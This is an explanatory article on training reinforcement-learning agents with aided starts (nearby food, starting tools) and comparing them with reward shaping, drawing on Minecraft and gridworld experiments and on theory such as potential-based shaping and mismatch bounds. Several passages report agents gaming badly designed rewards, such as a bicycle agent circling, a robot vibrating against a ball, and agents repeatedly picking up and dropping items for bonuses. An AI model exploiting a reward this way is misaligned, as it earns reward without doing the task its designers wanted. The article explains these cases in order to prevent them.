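# Starting items and nearby food for reinforcement-learning agents, and how they change what the agents learn

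## What a scaffolded start state is and how it differs from extra reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Many tasks are too hard to learn this way from scratch, because a program that starts out acting almost at random never reaches the reward and so has nothing to learn from. A common remedy is to start the program in an easier situation, with tools already in its inventory, food or a target object nearby, or some protection against an early death. A start state with these aids is an aided start, and the original task's start state is the bare start. Using aids that the designer plans to remove later is called scaffolding.

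Minecraft, a game in which players roam a world of blocks, mine materials and craft tools, provides a clean example. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced thousands of Minecraft tasks for training and testing agents, including two about staying alive. In one, the player starts from scratch. In the other, the prompt is "survive as long as possible given a sword and some food". Neither is trivial, since hunger grows with time, health drains, and zombies and skeletons come out at night. According to the software's documentation, *Benchmarking Suite*, both tasks give a reward of 1 for each day survived and 100 on success, so they differ only in what the player has at the start.

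### The parts of the problem

The agent is the system that learns. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule. An episode is one attempt, from the start state until the agent dies, succeeds or runs out of time.

Researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with six parts. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. In the survival task, a state covers the agent's health and hunger, its inventory, the time of day and the location of the nearest zombie, and an action might be a step forward or a swing of the sword. The dynamics P give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. They determine, for example, how likely a blow is to land and how long a block takes to break. The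 reward function R assigns a number to what happens. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. Finally, the start distribution ρ gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A sword therefore works the same way whether the agent spent ten minutes making it or started with it in its inventory.

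A reward is sparse when the agent receives it only for completing the whole task. The survival reward, at one point a day, is nearly sparse, and many other MineDojo tasks are fully sparse. Fan and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for success had a 0.0% success rate in test episodes at both milking a cow and shearing a sheep. With a hand-written reward for intermediate progress, the rates were 62.8% and 52.3%, though these are averages over three training runs that differed widely. Sparse reward was enough for 47.8% success in fighting a spider, perhaps because a spider, unlike a cow, comes to the agent.

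### Reward, start and dynamics

A designer can try to make survival easier to learn by changing R, ρ or P. Changing R can mean adding a small bonus for intermediate steps, such as picking up a sword or eating a meal, which is called reward shaping. Changing ρ can mean letting the agent begin with the sword in its hand, which is an aided start. Changing P means changing the rules of the world so that, for example, blocks break faster, hunger grows more slowly or zombies hit less hard. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems makes the same distinction on the page for its work on a hopping robot. Designers typically adjust R, while the institute's researchers study changes to the dynamics (P) and the initial conditions (ρ).

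Some aids are close to the line between a change to the start state (ρ) and a change to the rules (P). A loaf of bread in the starting inventory belongs to ρ, but a rule that grows a new loaf beside the agent whenever it eats one belongs to P. Similarly, armour is part of the start state, while invulnerability is a change in the rules. Co-Reyes and colleagues use both kinds of aid in their gridworlds, which are small worlds of square cells. They add docile deer that the agent can catch first to a hunting task (a change to ρ), and helpful workers who help less over time to a factory task (a change to P). In practice, the agent uses up a start-state aid through ordinary play, whereas a changed rule stays in force until somebody changes it back.

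### Extra reward and the loops it opens

Extra reward for progress is often harmful. Suppose a sword lies at the agent's feet, killing a zombie gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, and the kill comes 100 steps after the agent picks up the sword. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for picking up a sword and sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. An agent that picks up the sword and goes on to kill the zombie gets a discounted return of 1 + 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 38. An agent that picks up the sword and drops it over and over forever gets 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50. The optimal policy is now to keep picking up and dropping the sword, even though the bonus is a hundredth of the reward for the kill.

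Cutting the bonus to 0.1 fixes this case, since the loop is then worth only about 5. But a kill 500 steps away is worth less than 1 after discounting, so juggling again earns more reward. The safe size of the bonus depends on how far off the real reward is, which the designer may not know. Another fix is to penalize dropping things. In one of the reward schemes they tested, Co-Reyes and colleagues gave the agent 1 for picking up a resource and took away 100 for dropping it. A penalty like that removes the incentive to juggle, but it also punishes an agent that has a good reason to put something down.

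Such loops have occurred in real experiments. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage reproduced in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Klassen illustrates the mistake with a short track on which each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward followed by a step back gives a total of +1, and the agent can keep repeating the two steps. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in a football-playing robot, which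 earns reward for getting the ball and "vibrates" against it without ever trying to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and worked out a form that avoids them. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. Then, on each move from a state s to a next state s′, add to the ordinary reward

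F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra payments over an episode. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second move, discounted by one step, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so that after T steps only two terms are left:

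γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect s₀, the state in which the episode began. The other term goes to zero in an endless task, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the designer removes it by setting Φ to zero in every terminal state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this condition is easy to violate when a program learns the potential, and that violating it changes the solution the agent learns. When the condition holds, shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

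In the sword example, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the sword and 0 otherwise. Picking up the sword now gives a reward of 0.99, and dropping it gives a penalty of 1. The drop comes one step later, so its penalty is discounted to 0.99 and the two cancel exactly. An agent that goes on to kill the zombie also nets zero from the shaping, because it loses 0.01 on each step it carries the sword and the rest when the episode ends. The agent therefore gets about 37 for killing the zombie and nothing for repeatedly picking up and dropping the sword, which is the comparison the designer wanted.

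The converse of the 1999 result also holds. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of bonus is safe in every MDP, so a designer who uses one is relying on some further assumption about the task. Bahrpeyma points out that some other bonuses are safe under such assumptions.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed of learning still varies with the choice of potential. Klassen observes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the return that the best policy would earn from each state, but a designer who already had that function would hardly need to train an agent. Distance to the goal is a decent substitute on a grid, but it is much less obvious what potential to assign to a state in which the agent has three planks, half its health and an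 hour until nightfall. With an aided start, the designer does not have to choose a potential.

### Why a changed start leaves the best action alone

Write Q*(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over the next states s′ that the dynamics P allow. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q*. R appears in the equation, γ appears, and P enters through the average. The start distribution ρ does not appear at all. An agent at dusk with a sword, half its health and a zombie ten blocks away has the same best action whether it made the sword or began with it. So a designer can hand out swords and food freely without creating a profitable loop that the original task lacked, and needs no potential function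 to be sure of it. The two methods also combine, because the guarantee for potential-based shaping holds for any start distribution, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out.

Changes to P come with no such guarantee. If blocks break faster, digging a shelter may work better than fighting in a situation where, under the true rules, the agent would die before it finished digging. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto found this problem in a simulation of a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright. They biased the force on the cart to one side, roughly as if they had tilted the track, and a system that had learned to cope with one tilt did not work well on the other. It managed both only after they switched the tilt several times and retrained it each time.

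A changed start alters which states the agent practises in. Co-Reyes and colleagues explain the benefit with the mismatch coefficient, which compares how often the optimal policy visits each state with how often the policy in training does. When the reward is sparse, a beginner may have almost no chance of reaching the states that matter. The coefficient can then be arbitrarily large, and the known bounds on training time grow with it. A helpful start puts a bad policy in situations that only a good policy would otherwise reach. In this sense, scaffolding serves the same purpose as reward shaping, which adds reward where the beginner already is, but it leaves the reward unchanged and starts the beginner nearer to it.

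This invariance applies to which action is best, but the agent may not learn that action. An agent that always begins with a sword may never need to gather wood for one, so its policy for an empty-handed start can be close to arbitrary even if it plays every armed start perfectly. The invariance also requires that the agent can observe the relevant part of the state. MineDojo agents can observe their inventory, but if an agent could not, changing how often it starts with a sword would change what it should assume about its inventory, and therefore its best action.

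Experiments show that the choice of starting positions can matter a lot. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, took three standard simulated robots whose designers had already tuned the training environment, and undid one design choice at a time. They tested each result in an untuned environment. When they replaced the varied starting positions with a single one, a robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 and a humanoid's fell from 7,554 to 5,735, while a four-legged robot's rose slightly, from −45 to −17. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the task.

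Easy starts can also change the final policy, even when the best action in each state stays the same. *Syllabus* (2024), which presents software for arranging training tasks in sequence, includes a small test on the cart-and-pole problem. One agent began from a narrow range of cart positions that widened during training, and another trained on the full range throughout. The first agent learned a strong policy at first but ended with a weaker one than the second, though the physics and reward were the same for both. This is a toy problem that the second agent solved easily, so an easier start could not have helped much.

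### From training wheels to environment shaping

Making a task easier at first is about as old as modern reinforcement learning, although for a long time researchers changed the physics more often than the starting items. Selfridge and colleagues counted how many times their system failed before it could balance a pole for 10,000 time steps. It failed more than 250 times on a 2-metre track, but only 82 times in total when they started with a 4.8-metre track and shortened it in stages. With a pole cut to two-thirds of its length and mass, which is harder to balance, it failed 119 times from scratch and 73 times when it learned on the full-sized pole first. With a pole ten times heavier, it failed 86 times from scratch and 88 times when it learned on the light pole first (68 before the switch and 20 after). Starting with the light pole therefore helped only if the failures before the switch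 are not counted.

The word "shaping" came from behavioural psychology, and Randløv and Alstrøm borrowed ideas from that field for their bicycle work. Two years after their circling bicycle, Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, helped the agent by changing the simulated world instead of the reward. The world started out easier and gradually changed into the real one. The Max Planck Institute credits Randløv with first formalising the idea of training wheels, a temporary adjustment to the dynamics.

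In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) tried the idea on a physical robot, a single leg that learned to hop fast while attached to a boom. To make learning easier at first, they removed the weight that stood in for batteries and electronics. The policy had only two adjustable numbers, the offset and the amplitude of the hip's swing, so they could map the reward for the whole range of settings. At full weight, 20% of the settings earned any reward, compared with 25% at 84% of full weight and 46% at 69%. A learner that starts from a random setting is therefore more than twice as likely to earn some reward it can improve on at the lightest weight as at full weight. Altering P also has a drawback, because the best setting for the light robot was barely inside the region that earned any reward at full weight.

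In 2020, Co-Reyes and colleagues named the broader practice "environment shaping". They defined it as a change to the start distribution or the dynamics of the training environment, and offered it as an alternative to reward shaping. They took the word "scaffolding" from child development, where parents and teachers arrange a young learner's surroundings, and suggested that nature may do something similar when an animal first eats food that is readily supplied and has to forage once it runs out. In 2024, Park and colleagues widened "environment shaping" to cover nearly everything a designer adjusts by hand to make training work: rewards, observations, actions, start states, resets, and the order of tasks. The wider meaning suits their argument that this manual work is the main bottleneck in robot learning, but it makes reward shaping one kind of environment shaping. The 2020 meaning is more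 useful here because it distinguishes changes such as starting items from reward shaping.

In practice, designers mix the methods. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bicycle robot trained with one schedule for the reward and another for the conditions that end an episode early. In the waypoint-following task, the terrain also followed a schedule, becoming harder when the robot finished at or near its goal and easier when it did not.

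People who build language models now often use "scaffolding" in an unrelated sense, for the code around a model that assembles its prompts, runs the tools it calls and stores its notes between steps. "Harness" is a less ambiguous word for that code. A harness normally stays in place when people use the model, so it is fair to judge the two together. Scaffolding in the developmental sense is part of training, and should be judged by how well the agent performs after it is removed.

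## Estimating how much an easier start shortens the search for reward

Before adding an aid, a designer can check whether the unaided start is as hard as it looks by running an untrained agent and seeing how far it gets. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, did this in Minecraft for Plan4MC, their system for learning skills and chaining them together. They ran a policy that picks actions at random for 100 episodes in different worlds and recorded the greatest distance it reached from its starting point. They compared it with a hand-coded walker, which always jumps forward and turns left or right at random, and with a policy they had trained to explore.

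| Average greatest distance from the start, in blocks | 200 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Hand-coded walker | 7.1 | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| Trained explorer | 12.6 | 18.5 | 25.7 |

Trees on the plains are usually more than 20 blocks away, and the agents practised skills such as chopping wood in episodes of fewer than 1,000 steps. An agent that starts by acting at random will therefore hardly ever touch a tree.

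The random policy's distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. At that rate it would need about 8,000 steps to get 20 blocks away. That is long but not prohibitive, but the agent would also have to go in the right direction and then hit the trunk many times in a row. Starting three blocks from a tree removes most of the walk, so the agent mainly has to chop. Shortening the walk only partway may not help at all. Yuan and colleagues point out that the sparse-reward agents that never milked a cow or sheared a sheep began within 10 blocks of the animal.

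### From a product to a sum

Distance is only one part of the cost, because a long task also requires many things to go right in the same attempt. Co-Reyes and colleagues estimate this cost for their hunting task, in which the agent must pick up an axe, catch a deer and eat the food. Suppose that a task has k subtasks, that each needs H correct actions in a row, and that only one of the |A| available actions is correct at each step. An agent that acts at random completes one subtask with probability 1/|A|ᴴ and the whole task with probability 1/|A|ᵏᴴ. On average it needs about

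|A|ᵏᴴ

attempts to earn its first reward.

Now suppose that the agent meets the subtasks one at a time, beginning with the last. At first there is food close by, and the agent only has to stumble on it, which takes about |A|ᴴ attempts. When that food runs out, there are axes within easy reach. The agent already knows how to eat, so it only has to stumble on a deer, which takes another |A|ᴴ attempts. Finally it has to find an axe under the original conditions. The total is about

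k|A|ᴴ.

With five actions, four steps per subtask and three subtasks, the bare start takes 5¹² attempts, or about 244 million. The staged version takes 3 × 5⁴ attempts, or 1,875, and each attempt is also shorter.

Staging shortens the search because the agent learns each subtask before it begins to search for the next. From the bare start, an agent that gets the axe and catches the deer but fails at the food step gets no reward, learns nothing and has to start again. This comparison assumes that the staged agent remembers the earlier subtasks and still tries actions at random in the unfamiliar part of the task. An agent that has learned to wait where the food used to be could search less well than one acting at random.

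An aid can also reduce the base of the power rather than the exponent. If the deer walk towards the agent, more than one action in five brings them closer together. If two in five do, the 12-step task takes about 60,000 attempts (2.5¹²) instead of 244 million (5¹²), even though the agent still has to complete all 12 steps in a single attempt.

### The mismatch coefficient

The derivation above is a special case of an older result about start distributions. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, considered a designer who can restart the agent in states drawn from any chosen distribution μ, but who ultimately cares about the return from the original start distribution ρ. Their algorithm improves the policy in small steps and stops when it can no longer find a policy whose actions are noticeably better, on average, in the states that the agent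 visits. If the remaining average improvement is less than ε, the policy's return from the original start falls short of the best possible by at most

ε/(1 − γ)² × maxₛ [d*(s)/μ(s)],

where they scale the return to be an average reward per step. Here d*(s) is the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in state s when it begins from ρ, with early steps counting for more. The last factor, the largest ratio over all states, is the mismatch coefficient.

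The coefficient is large if a state that matters to a good player is rare among the training starts. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that this kind of ratio is infinite if μ leaves out such a state, and is at most the number of states if μ is uniform.

In Kakade and Langford's algorithm, the limit on the number of updates does not depend on the starting distribution μ. A badly chosen μ therefore does not raise that limit, but training may end with a poor policy. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. A designer does this by starting the agent beside a tree or with a pickaxe in its inventory.

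Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, used the same coefficient to bound training time. They studied a simple form of gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action in the direction that most increases the return. The best policy found so far is within ε of optimal once the number of updates T satisfies

T > 64γ|S||A| / [(1 − γ)⁶ε²] × (maxₛ [d*(s)/μ(s)])²,

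where |S| is the number of states. The square makes rare states very expensive. If an optimal policy spends 5% of its time at a furnace and only 0.001% of training episodes begin there, the ratio is 5,000, and the bound is 25 million times as high as it would be with a ratio of 1.

Co-Reyes and colleagues use a version that replaces μ in the denominator with the distribution of states the training policy visits. This version suits aided starts better, because an aid can help the agent reach an important state without placing it there.

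The bound is too loose to predict how many updates an agent will need. For a world with 100 states and five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed shortfall of 1 out of a maximum return of 100, it gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ updates even when the coefficient is 1, its best possible value. The bound is more useful for comparing starts, but it is still a worst-case guarantee for one method. The theorem assumes that the agent stores a separate set of probabilities for every state and knows the exact gradient. The agents in the gridworld experiments were neural networks that learned by estimating the value of each action, so the bound applies to them only by analogy.

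The learning method also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that natural policy gradient, a variant of gradient ascent, has a bound that does not contain the mismatch coefficient. But that result again assumes exact gradients, and an agent that has never seen a reward will estimate its gradient as zero. They also proved that ordinary gradient ascent can stall even with exact gradients, because on a long chain of states with a reward only at the end, the gradient can be exponentially small while the policy is still far from optimal. They note that algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states can solve the same chain in a number of steps polynomial in its length. A better exploration method is therefore sometimes an alternative to an easier start.

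### Three conditions on the sequence

Co-Reyes and colleagues extend the bound to a sequence of k training environments, in which the policy learned in one is the starting point for the next. In their hunting task the sequence arises by itself, because the agent eats the easy deer and is gradually left with the hard ones. The total training time is then proportional to

δ² + kn²,

where δ limits the mismatch between the untrained policy and the best policy in the first environment, and n limits the mismatch between the best policies in neighbouring environments. By this measure, the sequence is better than the bare start if the sum is less than the square of the bare start's own coefficient. The result depends on three conditions.

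The first environment must be easy enough that δ is small. Otherwise, the agent earns no reward there and has no useful policy to take into the next environment. This probably happens in Minecraft when the cow starts within 10 blocks of the agent, because a random policy gets only about 7 blocks from its start in 1,000 steps.

Neighbouring environments must also be similar for n to be small. If the designer removes the nearby food, the nearby axes and the docile deer all at once, an agent that has learned to eat what lies at its feet now faces nearly the whole hunting task. Its search is then about as long as it was from the bare start. In theory, smaller changes shorten the search a great deal. In the example with 12 correct actions, three stages of four actions give n = 625 and kn² of about 1.2 million, while 12 stages of one action give n = 5 and kn² = 300. The formula leaves out the work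 of building each stage and of deciding when the agent is ready for the next.

Finally, the last training environment must have the same start distribution as the test environment. Otherwise the theorem gives no guarantee for the test, because the agent may act optimally when food is within three squares without having learned to search for food that is farther away.

Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, give another reason to keep including the original starts. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so becoming more accurate in the aided states can make it less accurate elsewhere. An agent that stores a separate value for every state doesn't have this problem. To limit the bias in neural networks, they mixed altered starts with the original ones, and in their experiments only 10% of the agent's interactions came from episodes with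 altered starts.

### The factory measurement

Co-Reyes and colleagues also measured how much their aids shortened the search in a factory task, where the agent collects wood and metal from workers and combines them to make an axe. They ran a uniformly random policy without resets and recorded its hitting time, the average number of steps to the first reward.

| Version of the factory task | Hitting time in steps |
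|---|---|
| Original: workers do not wander at random | 908 ± 480 |
| Workers sometimes move at random | 657 ± 427 |
| Workers tend to walk towards the agent | 407 ± 223 |

The helpful workers cut the hitting time about 2.2-fold. Co-Reyes and colleagues treat hitting time as a rough proxy for the mismatch coefficient, since a policy that takes longer to reach the reward spends less of its time there. If the two are proportional, the bound on training time falls about 5-fold, a worthwhile improvement but far from an exponential one. The reported ranges overlap, and workers that moved at random produced half of the reduction in hitting time.

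The formula is also far off for the original task. The agent has six actions: four moves, pick up and drop. Even if getting the wood, getting the metal and combining them took only two correct actions each, |A|ᵏᴴ would be 6⁶, or 46,656 attempts, but the random policy needed 908 steps.

However, this is not a clean test of the derivation. Workers who approach the agent make each subtask easier, but the agent must still complete all of them, so the base shrinks and the exponent stays the same. The predicted change from a product to a sum applies to the hunting task, where food and axes are nearby, but the paper gives hitting times only for the factory.

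### Why a random walk on a small grid does better

The formula |A|ᵏᴴ gives the number of attempts needed to perform one exact sequence of actions. On a grid, many sequences lead to the same square, and an agent that steps in the wrong direction can step back. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) shows that worlds in which every move has an equally likely reverse move are often easy to explore at random. Most gridworlds have this property, and the time a random walk needs to try every action in every state grows only polynomially with their size.

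Physicists have worked out how long such a walk takes. From the formulas of Condamin, Bénichou and Moreau (2005), in *First-passage times for random walks in bounded domains*, the average number of steps to reach a target r squares away on a square grid of N cells is approximately

N(0.64 ln r + 1.03) − r²,

if the target is far from the edges. The gridworlds of Co-Reyes and colleagues had 8 × 8 squares. For a grid that small the formula is rough, but it gives about 106 steps to a target four squares away and 65 to a target on the next square. Moving the target from four squares away to one therefore speeds up the search only about 1.6-fold. If the agent had to guess the exact path with four possible moves, the same change would cut the number of attempts from 256 to 4.

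Progress also persists between subtasks. An agent that picks up wood still has it when it finds metal, and if it drops the wood, the wood stays on the floor nearby. So even from the bare start, the times for the subtasks tend to add up instead of multiplying, and an aid saves much less time than it would if they multiplied.

The exponential estimate is more accurate where mistakes undo progress. Liu and Brunskill describe a chain of n steps in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. A random policy takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the end. They compare this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that returns the player to the start point after a death. The time can also grow exponentially when a mistake moves the agent back only one step. In Kakade and Langford's chain, two of the three actions move the agent back one step and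 the third moves it forward one step. The expected time to the goal is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps, or more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves a similar worst-case result for agents that usually take the action estimated to be best and sometimes a random one.

Minecraft has features of both kinds of world. Walking is reversible, but a player who stops hitting a block before it breaks loses the progress on it, so chopping a tree is like the chain that sends the agent back to the beginning. A designer can therefore make a rough first estimate of an aid's value from how much progress a mistake would erase at the step the aid removes. Supplying a log saves a long run of uninterrupted blows, whereas moving a target a few squares closer on a small grid saves a short walk.

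Average hitting times also depend on the size of the world, and in a large world they can mislead. On a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares, the same formula gives about 1.9 million steps to a target four squares away and 1.0 million to a target on the next square. Both averages are large because a walker that misses the target early may wander for a very long time. A time limit on episodes cuts those walks short, so the relevant measure is how often the agent finds the target before the limit.

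For such tasks, the most direct test is to run the untrained policy from each candidate start, with the same time limit as in training, and count the episodes that earn any reward. If 100 episodes earn none, the success rate could be as high as about 3%, which would give about 300 rewards in 10,000 training episodes. If 10,000 episodes earn none, the rate is probably below 0.03%, which would give at most three rewards on average in 10,000 training episodes. Averaging the hitting time over only the successful episodes would make a bad start look good, because it leaves out every search that ran out of time.

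## Choosing between an easier environment and extra rewards

A bonus for intermediate progress can also lead an untrained agent to the reward, without changing the start state. To compare the two methods, researchers have to train agents with each one and test them all in the same environment, with neither aid present. Co-Reyes and colleagues did this, and their experiments are the most direct test of nearby food as a training aid.

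### Five tasks and their aids

Four of the tasks take place in 8 × 8 gridworlds, where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and carries one object at a time. It combines two objects by dropping the one it is carrying onto the other. The fifth task comes from Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, and its agent moves continuously instead of square by square.

| Task | What the agent must do | Aid during training |
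|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Pick up an axe and catch a deer that runs away | Extra docile deer that walk towards the agent |
| Scavenging | Find food and avoid predators | Food appears closer early on |
| Salad-making | Gather lettuce and carrots and combine them | Ingredients appear close by |
| Factory | Get wood and metal from workers and combine them into an axe | Workers tend to approach the agent, less so over time |
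| Unity food collector | Eat green spheres and avoid poisonous red ones | Spheres appear closer to the agent |

In the main experiments, each agent had one long life and was never reset to the start, even if it wandered into a corner. This is harder than ordinary training. In salad-making without aids or bonuses, agents trained this way solved 0% of the test worlds, while agents that returned to a start state after each success or every 200 steps solved 12%.

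All the agents learned by double DQN, a method in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. They used ε-greedy exploration, which means they took a random action some of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first 9,000 steps. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained 10 agents per method with different random seeds and tested them in 100 randomly generated worlds with no aids. The bonus-trained agents had an advantage in these tests because they had practised without aids from the beginning.

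### Aids against bonuses

Every agent earned a reward of 100 for completing the task. The distance-based scheme added 1 for picking up a resource and, on every step, subtracted 0.01 for each square between the agent and the next thing it needed. The one-time scheme added 1 for picking up a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. One group of aided agents earned no other reward, and another also earned 1 for picking up a resource.

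When tested without aid, the agents trained with aid did better than the agents trained with bonuses on all the tasks. The gap was clearest in hunting and the factory. The food collector has no intermediate resources to reward, so it is a weaker test of the bonuses.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also tried the axe-making task in a world with internal walls. The aided agents with the sparse reward again reached the highest test performance, and the distance-based agents did poorly. Walls probably make distance a poor guide, because an agent may have to move away from the metal to reach it. Without resets, the distance-based agents also spent much of their time stuck in corners. Getting stuck can't fully explain the gap, though, because the gap was larger with resets, when agents under every method covered the maze more evenly.

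### What the trained agents did

One aided hunter used resources that began on opposite sides of the map, too far apart for it to see both at once. Early in training, its resources had been close by, so it had learned to search after these ran out. Another aided hunter approached a deer that moved away at the last moment, then tried again and caught it. Both hunters finished within 15 steps. These are single runs picked as illustrations, so they do not show how often aided agents search this well.

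In the same illustrations, the agents trained with bonuses all ran out of time at 100 steps. A hunter trained with a distance-based bonus walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. A hunter trained with a one-time bonus picked up the axe and stood still. In the factory, an agent trained with a one-time bonus kept picking up the metal and dropping it.

Co-Reyes and colleagues blame the bonuses for all three failures, and the arithmetic partly supports this for the hunter with the distance-based bonus. The agent loses 0.01 per step while it stands next to the axe. Once it has the axe, its next target is a deer, and it loses 0.05 per step while it stays five squares away. The extra loss cancels the bonus for the axe in 25 steps, so an agent that cannot yet catch deer does better by leaving the axe alone. A potential-based bonus would reward getting closer instead of penalizing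 distance, which would remove most of this incentive.

The agent in the factory probably juggled because it had failed to learn, not because the reward encouraged it. If each drop carried a penalty of 100, as the paper describes, juggling was about the worst thing the agent could do. The penalty may even have caused the failure, because the agent has to drop the wood onto the metal, or the metal onto the wood, to make an axe. If the penalty applied to that drop too, it cancelled the entire reward for finishing.

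### Random change as a rival explanation

Nearby food makes a task easier, but it also varies what the agent meets during training, as the easy supply runs out and harder cases take its place. Perhaps variety alone is enough. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested this by making the world change at random, whatever the agent did, a property they call dynamism. In hunting, for example, it is the probability that a deer moves to a random neighbouring square on each step. They again tested the agents in the original, static worlds. The success rates in salad-making were:

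| Training world | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0% | 12% |
| Randomly changing | 70% | 95% |

Random change without resets therefore did far better than resets without random change. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. In salad-making, dynamism is how often lettuce and carrots grow at random places, so a more dynamic world probably also contains more food, some of it close to the agent. In scavenging, dynamism makes predators wander instead of chasing, which Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge is easier. In the factory, randomly moving workers also shortened the search for the first reward.

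They attribute this to random change acting as a "soft" reset, which brings the agent into new situations when it would otherwise be stuck. To support this, they measured how evenly a random policy spreads its visits over the factory's possible states. As the probability of a random move rose from 0 to 0.1, the spread grew from the equivalent of about 500 equally visited states to about 4,400. However, the grid has only 64 squares, so these states must include more than the agent's position. If they include the workers' positions, part of the increase just reflects the workers moving around.

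Agents trained with a 0.5 probability of change did worse in the tests than those trained with 0.1. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that too much change makes long sequences of actions hard to plan.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found support for freeing stuck agents. They trained simulated robots both without resets and with a small chance of a random reset on every step. With soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, the resets improved performance by 201% on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. Plots from a run with another algorithm and no resets showed the humanoid trapped for long periods in a small, poor region.

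But in a swimming task, resets improved soft actor-critic's performance by 1,384% for nearly the opposite reason. Without resets, the agent visited a wider range of states but learned less, because one of its joint angles could grow without limit and kept producing unfamiliar observations. When Wan and colleagues represented the angle as a value within one full turn, three of the four algorithms improved greatly without resets. Wider coverage therefore helps only if the extra states are useful for the task.

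Variety can also help agents that start afresh on every attempt. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analysed an agent that learns to reach a moving target and earns most of its reward for finishing close to it. Suppose first that the target always ends up in the same place, and that the untrained agent's average aim is off by d times the effective width of the target. For large d, the learning time grows roughly as

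e^(d²/2) / d².

Doubling the error from three widths to six makes training more than 100,000 times as long. If the target's endpoint also depends on something that varies a lot between attempts, such as its velocity, the agent at first learns to respond to the velocity in the wrong way. This scatters its endpoints, so some of them hit the target. Training time then grows only as about the cube of the error, and the same doubling makes training about eight times as long. The result assumes very large variation and a simple linear policy that fixes all the moves in advance. It shows that variety can replace an exponential search with a polynomial one, but not that it will do so in a gridworld.

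Other evidence suggests that variety alone is a weak substitute for well-chosen help. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) trained agents to drive a fire engine across an 8 × 8 burning forest. Some practised only on the hard test map, and others on a sequence of six maps. The sequences were either random, random but sorted from easy to hard, or designed by a search program to increase steadily in difficulty. The success rates on the test map were:

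| Practice per map | Test map only | Random maps | Random maps, sorted | Designed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 steps | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 steps | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Random variety helped a lot, but the designed sequence helped much more. Sorting the random maps made almost no difference. With averages taken over 30 sequences, the gaps between the sorted and unsorted versions are equivalent to about one sequence. The steady spacing of the designed maps may have mattered more than their order, and a sequence of only the two hardest maps had a success rate of 0%. The designed sequence also ended on the test map. If the random sequences did not, that could explain much of its advantage.

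The agents that practised only on the test map had some intermediate rewards, including 1 for reaching water, but still scored an average of 0. They probably learned to stay on the roads, where steps carried no penalty, and never reached the goal.

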